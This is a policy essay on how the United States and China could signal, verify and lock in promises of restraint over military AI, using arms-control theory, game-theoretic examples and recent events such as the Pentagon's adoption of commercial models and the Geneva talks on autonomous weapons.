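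The choice of row is disputed too. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that a blurred border still had plenty of land clearly on either side. Both men were talking about objects that everyone could recognise as weapons. Dual-use technology is harder to recognise, so Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article *Dual Use Deception* redefines distinguishability as how easily military activity can be told from civilian activity. The criteria are a technology's physical appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it to military use. A rival watching another country's AI has to work out whether the software is military before it can ask whether it is for attack or defence.

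Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to be hard to agree. They compared 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to agree limits on almost all those that were widely used and whose military uses were hard to tell from civilian ones, including drones and cyber weapons. In the late 1970s, for example, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use the Shuttle as a weapon, but could not find a way to prove it. Their statement did not ease Soviet concern about what the Shuttle could do.

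Vaynman and Volpe's theory is about negotiated arms control, but a government can make a promise without negotiating. They suggest that states might do better to limit behaviour than capabilities when a technology is this hard to control, and promises of human control do roughly that. The disadvantage, they acknowledge, is that a rival can respond to a breach only after the damage is done.

Civilian use can also calm a rival. Jervis observed that a new railway or port alarms other states more if it has no commercial value, because its only use would then be military. A data centre full of paying customers has a clear commercial purpose, so building one is poor evidence of aggression. But a rival can infer little about peaceful aims from a state's decision to keep the data centre in civilian use, because an aggressive state would also want the revenue.

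### The price of changing one's mind

How much a state loses by pledging restraint depends partly on conversion time, the wait between abandoning the pledge and fielding the missing capability. In an invented example, being trusted is worth 6 points to either a hostile or a benign state, perhaps because its rival buys fewer weapons. A hostile state loses 1 point for each month of conversion because it wants to attack, while a benign state loses 0.1 because it would need the capability only if attacked.

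| Conversion time | Cost to a hostile state | Cost to a benign state | Who makes the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 0.2 | Both |
| 24 months | 24 | 2.4 | Only the benign state |
| 72 months | 72 | 7.2 | Neither |

If converting the civilian capability to military use takes 24 months, a hostile state would lose 24 points by pledging restraint and gain only 6, so it refuses, and a pledge proves that the state is benign. If conversion takes 2 months, the hostile state loses only 2 points for the same gain, so it signs too. The rival then learns nothing from the pledge, even though the wording is the same and both types of state may keep it for years. The pledge separates the two types only when conversion takes between 6 and 60 months. Above 60 months, even a benign state refuses to pledge because it is afraid to go without the military capability.

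A rival also has to know which row of the table applies. Suppose it initially puts the probability that the state is benign at 0.5 and thinks conversion is equally likely to take 2 months or 24, while the state knows which is true. A benign state signs in either case and a hostile one signs only if conversion is quick, so a signature raises the rival's probability to 0.67. The cautious receiver in the earlier example needed 0.80 to hold back. To reach that level, the rival would have to be at least 75 per cent sure that conversion is slow. Whether a diplomatic promise works could therefore depend on a dispute among engineers about how quickly an army can adopt software.

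Conversion time also matters for safety. If the rival needs 12 months to rebuild its own forces, a 24-month conversion gives it a year to notice the breach and still be ready. With a 2-month conversion, the rival would be 10 months late even if it noticed on the first day.

Civilian progress can shorten the time it takes to convert civilian AI to military use, even if the pledge stays the same. Something similar happened with nuclear energy, where the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe quote a 1968 State Department paper that concluded that the countries with the most advanced peaceful programmes would be closest to having a bomb. Better commercial models may likewise reduce the work an army has to do itself. If conversion time fell from 24 months to 4, a hostile state that had once refused to sign the pledge would now gladly sign it.

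### How long would an army need?

Converting civilian AI to military use could be quick, partly because general-purpose models already do much of what a military staff does. They summarise reports, compare plans and look for patterns in large datasets. An army has to wait for a factory to build another tank, but it can copy a model to a thousand headquarters as fast as it can send the file. It still needs chips to run the copies, though it may not need new ones. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

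The Pentagon has adopted commercial AI quickly by its own standards. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, and more than 1.3 million people used it within five months, according to departmental figures (MPost, *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms*). By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to bring their technology onto classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). Armed forces use such networks for mission planning and weapons targeting (The Decoder, *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*). The Pentagon also wanted the models to find patterns in intelligence and support planning in real time (Financial Express, *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech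 companies*). Most of these companies sell much the same products to banks and law firms.

Deployment looks slower for individual products. OpenAI signed its agreement for GenAI.mil in February 2026. In June, the company expected ChatGPT to appear there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Even the world's richest armed forces, under orders to hurry, took more than six months to give their staff a popular chatbot for unclassified work. xAI had also reached an agreement by February, and its Grok model joined the platform on the same day as ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

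Removing a model also takes time. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026) described the resulting migration as fast-tracked in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Yet officials were still moving classified work to other companies' models in September and expected to finish by October, even though swapping one chatbot for another should be among the easiest changes an army can make.

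A government preparing for war could skip some of this by waiving the security tests, ignoring the lawyers and seizing whatever computers it needed. The delays of 2026 are therefore better evidence about peacetime bureaucracy than about how fast a determined aggressor could move. But the Pentagon's staff received only access to a tool at the end of August. An army that wants to fight differently also has to decide who acts on the tool's advice, rewrite its procedures, and train thousands of officers until they can follow them under fire without stopping to ask.

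In a 2026 paper on AI and nuclear risk, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces usually gain an advantage by building a new capability into training, doctrine and organisational routines, and less often by inventing it. How fast AI changes therefore matters less than how fast armies can absorb it, a process the centre considers slow. It concludes that an agreement made now would govern capabilities that stay in flux for "years rather than months".

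When Germany invaded France in 1940, for example, the French had tanks but had not arranged them in a way that would work, and they could not devise and practise a better arrangement in the few weeks they had. Jervis quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that a properly concentrated reserve of French tanks could have cut off the German advance and turned it into a disaster.

Armies may absorb language models faster than they absorbed earlier machines such as the tank, so history may be a poor guide here. A model can answer an officer's questions about how to use it, draft the new manual and play the enemy in an exercise. GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users suggest that people learn to use chatbots without much help. But they used it for a range of administrative and analytical tasks, where a bad answer usually wastes an hour of someone's time. Horowitz notes that armed forces are often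 conservative about new capabilities, and they have good reason to be when a mistake could sink a ship.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. An army could probably give its analysts a commercial model within weeks if it had to. It would need much longer, perhaps years, to build a force that fights well because of AI. A promise of restraint is informative to the extent that it gives up building such a force.

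### What a promise about integration gives up

A promise about military use can restrict military integration, which, if Perry World House is right, is the hard part of building military AI. A state that built up only civilian AI would then have the technology but no forces that had practised using it. Critics of declared restraint argue that a state gives up nothing important if it keeps its laboratories, chips and engineers, and they would be right if those were the hard part.

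How much a promise of restraint reveals about intent depends on which step it rules out. Suppose an army needs 24 months to bring AI into its targeting, including installation, new procedures and exercises. If a government promises to keep AI out of targeting altogether and later changes its mind, it still has all 24 months of work to do. In the example above, a hostile state would refuse to make that promise. If a government promises only that an officer will approve every target the software proposes, it can do nearly all the work while keeping its word. Changing its mind would then mean removing the officer and adjusting its procedures, which might take 2 months, so a hostile state would be willing to make this promise.

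The existing texts mostly resemble the second promise. The Political Declaration calls for training, testing and safeguards as states adopt military AI, and the Shenzhen understanding, according to Bessent, calls for a person to be involved. Neither calls for an army to stay unprepared. Still, an army that has always trained with an approving officer may find it awkward to do without one. Its software may pause for an answer, its units may expect that pause, and its commanders may never have learned to trust the machine alone. This makes the promise slightly harder to abandon, but probably wouldn't delay removing the officer by many months.

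Slow absorption makes a promise of restraint a weaker signal in one respect. If an army could not have used AI effectively before 2030 anyway, a hostile government loses little by renouncing it until 2028. A government that chooses the date of its attack in advance can keep its promise for years, then resume work 24 months beforehand without delaying the attack. It loses the full 24 points only if the opportunity for war comes as a surprise.

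That government gives up secrecy instead. It has to spend two years retraining an army it said it would not retrain, and its rival may see this in time to react. Jervis treated an army's organisation as evidence of what it could do. Militias with short terms of service and slow mobilisation are bad at invading, and their neighbours know it. An army that had never exercised with AI would be a weaker example of this. How much this reassured a rival would depend on whether it could see the army's exercises.

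### Four uses compared

Conversion time and the balance between attack and defence vary across uses of AI, so a promise of restraint may be informative for some uses and not others. The placings below are rough judgments.

| Use | Jervis's case | Conversion time | What a promise to abstain would tell a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Probably doubly dangerous | Short for the tools | Very little |
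| Intelligence analysis | Looks alike; the advantage is unclear | Weeks to months | Little |
| Autonomous weapons | Often looks alike; the advantage depends on range and number | Long for a large force | Most of the four |
| Nuclear warning | Close to doubly stable | Long | Little about aims |

Cyber operations are the critics' strongest example. Security companies routinely look for weaknesses in software to repair them, and an attacker can use the same findings to break in. Planning a large attack on a particular network may still take months, because the attackers have to learn how it works and gain a foothold, but they can do this in secret, so the delay gives the victim no warning. Jervis thought weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which is another reason to place cyber operations in the doubly dangerous case.

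Civilian AI is almost as easy to convert to intelligence analysis, because companies already pay for very similar work. Such analysis also helps a defender who fears attack as much as it helps an attacker. A state that promised not to use AI on its satellite photographs would be more vulnerable to surprise. A sensible benign state would therefore refuse to make that promise, so the promise can't help identify benign states.

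Restraint on autonomous weapons is more promising as a signal. Vaynman and Volpe observe that many military drones look the same as civilian ones, and a hobby shop can supply a few of them. But a force large enough to invade a country needs factories, explosives, stores of spare parts, and units that have practised together. Jervis considered a force defensive if it could stop an enemy at the border but could not travel far beyond it. This suggests that an autonomous gun guarding a harbour entrance would worry a neighbour less than a drone that can fly 800 kilometres and choose its own target. A government that gave up the long-range drones and kept the harbour guns would give up more of what an aggressor wants than of what a defender needs.

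Nuclear warning is the exception to the idea that slow conversion makes a promise informative. Almost no civilian organisation needs to recognise an incoming missile. Horowitz explains that developers would have to train such a system on simulated data, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from. Testing it well enough to trust would presumably take years. But Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive, and a benign state wants good warning as much as a hostile one does. Suppose that either type of state loses 0.3 points for each month it goes without AI here. If conversion takes 10 months, both lose 3 points and sign, but if it takes 24 months, both would lose 7.2 points and neither signs. Signing doesn't distinguish the two types at any conversion time, because slow conversion makes a promise informative only when the hostile state loses more by going without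 the capability.

### The problem of size

A large civilian lead in AI can alarm a rival even if the leader keeps every promise about military use. Jervis described the same problem with the British navy, which Britain needed to protect its trade. A fleet large enough for that could also raid any coast, stop any country's shipping and cut off its colonies. Other governments could worry about this even if Britain intended none of it.

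With ordinary weapons, a rival can ask whether a country has more than it needs for defence. In January 1939, Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, so it could not want more arms for defence. This argument works only if there is a point at which a country has enough arms to defend itself. Civilian AI has no such point, because customers may always want more of it, so a rival cannot tell from the number of data centres whether they reflect a government's ambitions or commercial demand.

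The lead also raises the standard of confidence a state needs before it can rely on a promise. The 80 per cent standard in the earlier example assumed a loss of 4 points from trusting a hostile state. If the other side's lead raises that loss to 19 points, the standard rises to 95 per cent. A promise could raise Beijing's confidence in Washington from 70 to 85 per cent and still fall short, because American companies had meanwhile made mistakenly trusting Washington more dangerous.

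The size of the possible loss depends on whether a lead would last. Daley argues that both countries might accept some monitoring of large AI projects if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a big enough lead would be decisive, the country ahead has no reason to accept limits that might weaken it, and its rival would have every reason to fear that lead, whoever gives the orders. In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warned that AI could spur arms races and encourage riskier nuclear postures.

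A secure nuclear force is the best protection for a country that is behind, because if it can retaliate after any attack, it can tolerate a good deal of inferiority elsewhere. Horowitz thinks that states confident of their ability to retaliate are also less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. A country that wanted to reassure such a rival might therefore promise not to use AI to hunt the rival's missile submarines. Jervis suggested this kind of restraint in 1978, without reference to AI, as a way for a state to show that it did not want to exploit the other. He also saw the objections that a navy studies how to find submarines partly to protect its own, and that it hunts attack submarines to keep shipping lanes open.

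Those objections would make the promise hard to write, and it would be hard for a rival to check. But a state that wanted to threaten nuclear war without fear of retaliation would lose much more by making the promise than a state that only wanted to be left alone. Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding mentions submarines.

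## Checking a pledge and making it harder to reverse

A promise not to use AI to hunt submarines would reassure a rival more if the rival could check whether the navy was keeping it. The promises governments have made are no easier to check, because most concern what happens inside a command post.

### What a rival can see

Suppose two countries own the same model of armed drone. In one, the software shows each target to an officer, and the drone attacks only if she presses a key. In the other, somebody has changed a setting so that the drone attacks unless the officer objects within ten seconds. The drones have the same wings, engine and warhead, so satellite images can't show which setting each one uses. An army could also change the setting on the morning of an attack.

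Even an army that requires an officer to approve every strike may not give her much of a choice. If the software proposes 20 targets an hour, she has three minutes for each, but at 200 an hour she has only 18 seconds. A rival could distinguish the two cases only if it knew how many targets she received and what she saw on her screen.

An attack does not necessarily show whether a pledge was kept. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. It adds that public information does not always show how far humans took part in a particular attack.

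A rival still has some evidence to work with.

| Evidence | What it may show | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Who has to approve an attack, on paper | An army can publish one manual and follow another |
| Exercises | Whether drones stop attacking when they lose contact with their operators | A government can stage an exercise for foreign satellites |
| Procurement | How many drones, radio links and operators' consoles an army buys | Some contracts are secret, and civilian orders can hide military ones |
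| Testing standards | How reliable a weapon must be before the army accepts it | Officials can waive the standard |
| Conduct in war | How quickly strikes follow one another, and what is inside captured weapons | It comes after the damage, and the software may have changed since |

Procurement may be the most useful of these in peacetime. An army that buys 10,000 attack drones and trains 200 operators could have a person approve each target if it launched the drones in small batches, but not if it launched them all at once. A rival would want to know why it had bought so many.

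Governments also study each other's wars. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran, according to The Straits Times. From the pace of those strikes, he could have learned more about how much the software helped than about who approved the targets.

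Weak evidence can add up. Suppose an army that keeps its promise shows a working link between drones and operators in nine exercises out of ten, and an army that secretly breaks it does so in six out of ten. A rival that starts at 50 per cent and sees the link in each of five exercises should be 88 per cent sure that the army is keeping its promise. This assumes that the exercises are independent, and if the army staged all five, the rival has learned very little.

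### Why governments refuse inspectors

Inspectors could learn far more than satellites can show. They could sit beside the officer, count the targets and watch what she does. A state that lets the other side inspect can remove the fear of secret cheating that is usually used to explain arms races. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom allow this because a visit that reveals cheating may also reveal how to attack the host.

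In their model, one state may build a weapon and another watches it. The watcher needs a good enough chance of detecting any cheating. Let λ be the chance that a month of secret work produces the weapon, and τ the chance that the watcher detects the work if the weapon is still unfinished. The watcher notices a finished weapon in any case, so cheating comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a deal deters cheating if

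[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the benefit the deal creates, which the watcher can use to reward compliance and withdraw after a breach. G is what the finished weapon would be worth to the cheater compared with the punishment for getting caught, and k is the cost of a month's work.

With invented values of 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, a month of cheating is worth 3 points if the chance of finishing the weapon in that month is 10 per cent. To be deterred, the cheater must face at least a 30 per cent chance of losing the 10 points, so the watcher has to detect unfinished work 22 per cent of the time. If the chance of finishing is 20 per cent, the watcher has to detect it 63 per cent of the time. Doubling the monthly chance of finishing almost triples the detection rate the watcher needs, so a short conversion time makes a promise harder to check, as well as less of a sacrifice to make.

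The deal also has to be safe for the host. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking, or by building weapons that exploit the host's weaknesses, than by keeping the deal. Suppose any access that raised detection above 40 per cent would also reveal the host's command posts. The two states could then make a deal about the slower weapon but not the faster one, which requires a higher detection rate.

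In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed only cheating, however tempting the weapon. Deals fail when inspections would also expose other secrets kept at the same sites. Coe and Vaynman expect this problem to be worse where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. By that reasoning, China would usually risk more than the United States by admitting inspectors, whatever its intentions.

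The risk that inspection will expose weaknesses looks severe for military AI. To check that an officer really chooses the targets, an inspector would have to see what she sees, including what the sensors can detect and how the software ranks targets. The inspector might also notice the software's mistakes. An enemy who knew that it confused a certain kind of lorry with a missile launcher could use those lorries as decoys.

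The article's most striking historical case is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed inspectors anyway. They wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and examine the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam's domestic opponents. In recorded meetings, Iraqi officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

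Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That may be too confident, since Washington was trying to remove Saddam in any case. But they show convincingly that a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating when the host has something else to hide. The Americans were wrong about Iraq's weapons and, given its plans, probably right about its aims, but they could not have inferred either from its refusal to admit inspectors.

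Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections. Battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open dockyards, where spies could watch them. No such agreement emerged for air forces, partly because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly turn to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because they would show how little it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany. An army might be just as reluctant to show AI that works badly as AI that works well.

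Some inspections succeed. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. Later in the decade, the Americans suggested intrusive inspections at a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

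No comparable sensor currently monitors the approval of targets. A sealed recorder could, in principle, report only how long each officer took over each decision. But the host country would have to trust that the device recorded nothing else, and inspectors would need assurance that the army was not also fighting with machines that had no recorder.

Good inspection, like a heavy penalty, makes a promise safer to rely on without making it evidence of peaceful aims. Coe and Vaynman point out that if monitoring is sufficient, a state's aims do not matter, because even an aggressive state would lose by cheating. A state's willingness to admit inspectors may be better evidence, provided that a hostile state would have more to hide from them.

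New technology may not ease the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) observes that small satellites and AI can help states monitor agreements, but that the same information may have harmful uses. For instance, a program that counts a rival's drone launchers to verify a treaty also produces a list of targets.

### How deeply the technology is embedded

How much an inspector learns by accident depends partly on the technology he is inspecting. Vaynman and Volpe also consider a technology's integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. An inspector in a uranium plant learns about uranium, but one who studies the software in a drone may learn about every other drone that runs the same software.

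Putting the two measures together gives four groups, with different records of arms control.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian | Hard to tell military from civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with varied forms of monitoring | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

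The nuclear case shows how inspections can reassure a rival. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. They could tolerate the espionage because it would reveal little about West Germany's other forces.

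A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviet military had moved its missiles into underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed limits.

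Coe and Vaynman attribute that change to better satellites. In the later article, Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the rockets, which had become easier to tell apart. Both probably mattered, since verification still required photographs of the silos. But the difference matters for AI. If better surveillance was enough, the United States and China might one day be able to check each other's promises by improving their spying. If the technology had to change, they may have to wait until military AI no longer resembles commercial AI.

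So far, military AI seems to be getting harder to distinguish from civilian AI, as happened with drones. Military drones were easy to distinguish from civilian ones until about 2006, according to the article's coding, and then cheap commercial drones spread. Armed forces are now adopting commercial AI models much as they adopted commercial drones.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone". Any sign that a system was military would probably be in its source code. To find it, a rival would need access to the system's inner workings. The owner would refuse, because the same methods would be used in its other weapons and its companies' products. Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges".

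Their forecast about AI extends the theory to a kind of technology they did not test. Their 24 technologies, some of which they divide by period to make 29 cases, are all weapons or vehicles that carry weapons. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and improving other weapons is most of what AI does. They also graded their own cases, though by rules they published. They found strong support for the theory in 23 cases, moderate support in one and neutral results in five, and counted no case against it.

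AI also covers many different technologies. Software that recognises incoming missiles has few uses and almost no civilian counterpart, so it might belong in the same category as long-range rockets or nuclear technology. A narrow promise about nuclear warning could therefore be easier to check than a broad one about "military decisions". But a rival would still have to get someone into the warning centre, which is among the last places either country would open to the other.

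States do sometimes make promises about technologies in the dead zone. For example, they banned biological weapons in a convention that has no means of verification. Being unable to check a promise evidently does not stop governments from making one, and it may even make signing easier for a government that intends to cheat.

### Secrecy and delay

If checking gets harder as a technology spreads, states have good reason to agree on limits early. Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that they rarely do because of secrecy. A leading country hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals are secretive too, so it cannot tell how close behind they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually close to use or already in use, and the leader is in a competition it cannot win. The paper supports this with a formal model, two little-known cases (weapons that alter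 the weather and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea) and data on early agreements since 1850.

According to Canfil, early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its lead will be short. Beijing might therefore conclude from an American promise of restraint either that Washington has peaceful aims, or that American officials have seen intelligence about Chinese laboratories and want to set the rules while they are still ahead. A hostile state that expected its rival to catch up would also want to set the rules early.

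Canfil's later journal article, *The Opacity Trap* (2026), is about why states wait to govern new technologies. Perry World House cites it for the point that governments want to stay flexible while they are still learning what a technology can do. The centre thinks that this wish for flexibility, rapid technical change and the role of private companies are all real obstacles, but that people often overstate them. Private companies may even help, because some standards and tests for commercial AI are already public. Two governments can refer to a published test in an agreement without disclosing a secret programme.

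### Proposals for Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, security specialists Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for reducing the risks of military AI. Both take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reported that neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed their ideas.

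Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding illustrate the problem. A definition might set a minimum time for each decision and a maximum number of targets per officer, and require that the officer can see the original sensor images. Evidence from a defector or a captured console could then prove a breach, which is impossible while "involved" can mean anything. A rival still could not tell from the definition alone whether an army was complying.

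The negotiations might reveal more than the definition. A government that held out for a limit of five seconds per target would reveal something about its plans to its rival. But a careful hostile government would agree to three minutes and ignore the limit.

Both specialists also propose limits on cyberattacks. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. They worry that an autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim could not tell whether an attack was accidental or ordered.

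These limits would reduce that danger if both sides observed them. They are weak evidence of a government's aims, because one planning to disable its rival's nuclear forces could still have a colonel start the attack. Under a promise not to break into nuclear command systems at all, an aggressor would have to give up much more of what it wants. Compliance would also be easier to judge, since any intrusion traced to the other government would be a breach, whether a person or an AI system began it. Intelligence agencies on both sides would probably object, because they want to know what is happening inside those systems.

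Jiang's third idea is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that existing military hotlines work well enough to help much. In February 2023 Chinese officials would not take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Freeman says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

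That would be far too slow for an incident between two pieces of software. If Freeman is right, silence during a crisis would also be weak evidence of Chinese intentions, because the bureaucracy would be silent whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September partly fulfils this proposal. Its existence reveals little about either government's aims, but its use over several years could reveal more. If Beijing reported a malfunction that Washington had not noticed, it would be admitting a weakness it could have hidden. The channel would be little more than a means of communication if Beijing reported only what Washington already knew.

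A government could also use the channel to lie, describing a deliberate cyberattack as an accident to gain a few hours. To guard against this, the two countries could agree in advance on what evidence a caller should provide, such as the time it shut the program down. The victim could check that against what it saw on its own networks.

Officials could also exchange testing practices, which Bessent described as one aim of the wider AI dialogue. An American team might explain how many trials a targeting program has to pass, how often it may fail, and whether the tests include jammed radios and damaged cameras. A Chinese officer would learn that the Americans had thought about accidents, and might copy a useful method, but he wouldn't know whether they had applied these practices to the weapons aimed at China. He could learn that from the actual test results, which the Americans would keep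 secret because they would also show the conditions in which the weapons fail.

The Chinese and American bureaucracies are also poorly matched. The Straits Times notes that China has assigned AI to its foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles. In Washington, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it. Chinese diplomats may be able to discuss all the proposals together, while an American delegation has to settle its internal disagreements before it can answer.

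### Making a promise harder to drop

A rival that can't check a promise well may still be reassured if the promise would be hard or slow to abandon. Section 1638, the American law on AI and nuclear safeguards, is one example, because an attempt to repeal it in Congress would publicly warn Beijing. A stronger law could require the Pentagon to certify each year that humans approve certain attacks, which would give officials who knew the certification was false a reason to come forward.

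The warning works only if a government changes the law before breaking the promise. It could instead secretly reinterpret the law or grant itself a waiver. American courts, journalists and opposition politicians make that risky, though they have often taken years to uncover secret programmes. A Chinese law would reassure Washington less, because the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts.

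Cancelling a programme is more tangible than making a pledge, but software is easier to restore than a ship. When a government scraps a half-built ship, it loses the money it spent and has to start the work again. A ministry can delete a targeting program in front of foreign journalists and keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive. The engineers also remember how they built it. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes in the 1990s but kept the people who could restart them, which helped to make its disarmament hard to believe.

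A cancellation is more convincing when it removes things that take a long time to replace, such as drone factories, stores of explosives and trained units. It also has to cover something the government was likely to use. Armies regularly cancel weapons that cost too much or do not work, and a rival will suspect that the government did so here and is presenting it as restraint.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons would combine several of these obstacles to reversal. In most countries the legislature would have to approve it, officials would have to rewrite their rules, and other members would complain about a breach. The obvious place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state has to give a year's notice before leaving the convention.

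The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported such rules within a fairly short time. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so any one opponent could have blocked the proposal.

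The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

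According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις* (2026), a Greek report, Russia did the most to weaken the result. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Some observers and former military officers now think states should prepare to negotiate in a forum where one country could not stop the rest. A treaty made that way would probably not include Russia or the United States, so it would do little to reassure anyone about them.

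The American position in Geneva fits poorly with what happened in Shenzhen. On Friday, Bessent said on television that no major operation should begin without a human, and by Saturday morning his government had helped block negotiations on a binding rule about human control. An official in Beijing could reasonably infer that Washington was willing to say this but not be bound by it. That does not show that Washington plans to attack anyone. The proposed rules would have covered many weapons besides those in Bessent's remarks, and a benign state might refuse a binding limit if it expected Russia to cheat.

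Its fear would be fair, because a treaty would be no easier to check than a pledge. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. An inspector could not tell whether a weapon complied by looking at it from the outside. As with the Lima statement, the main benefit would be a standard for judging breaches discovered in other ways.

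Governments can also learn from how companies have behaved. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, applied the four kinds of signalling cost to AI. Its cases covered military AI, democratic governments' AI policies and the release of language models. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks that took time to write and exposed the model's faults. According to the CSET report, the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed this signal of caution because it had set off a rush among competitors. Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product, and so gave up an early lead it could not recover.

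Anthropic's delay was the signal that required the greater sacrifice, but an army would find it hard to copy. Claude was released a few months later and plainly worked, so outsiders could believe that the company had shown restraint. A state that never fields a weapon cannot prove in this way that it could have. Its rival may think that the weapon failed, and to prove otherwise the state would have to demonstrate the capability it had promised not to use.

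In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust without waiting for a treaty. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the other side says, and invites a concession in return. The concession should be easy to verify and should leave the country able to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. If it takes advantage, the first side resists and then tries again. Kydd's game supports this approach, provided that the concessions grow until a hostile state would rather stop than match them.

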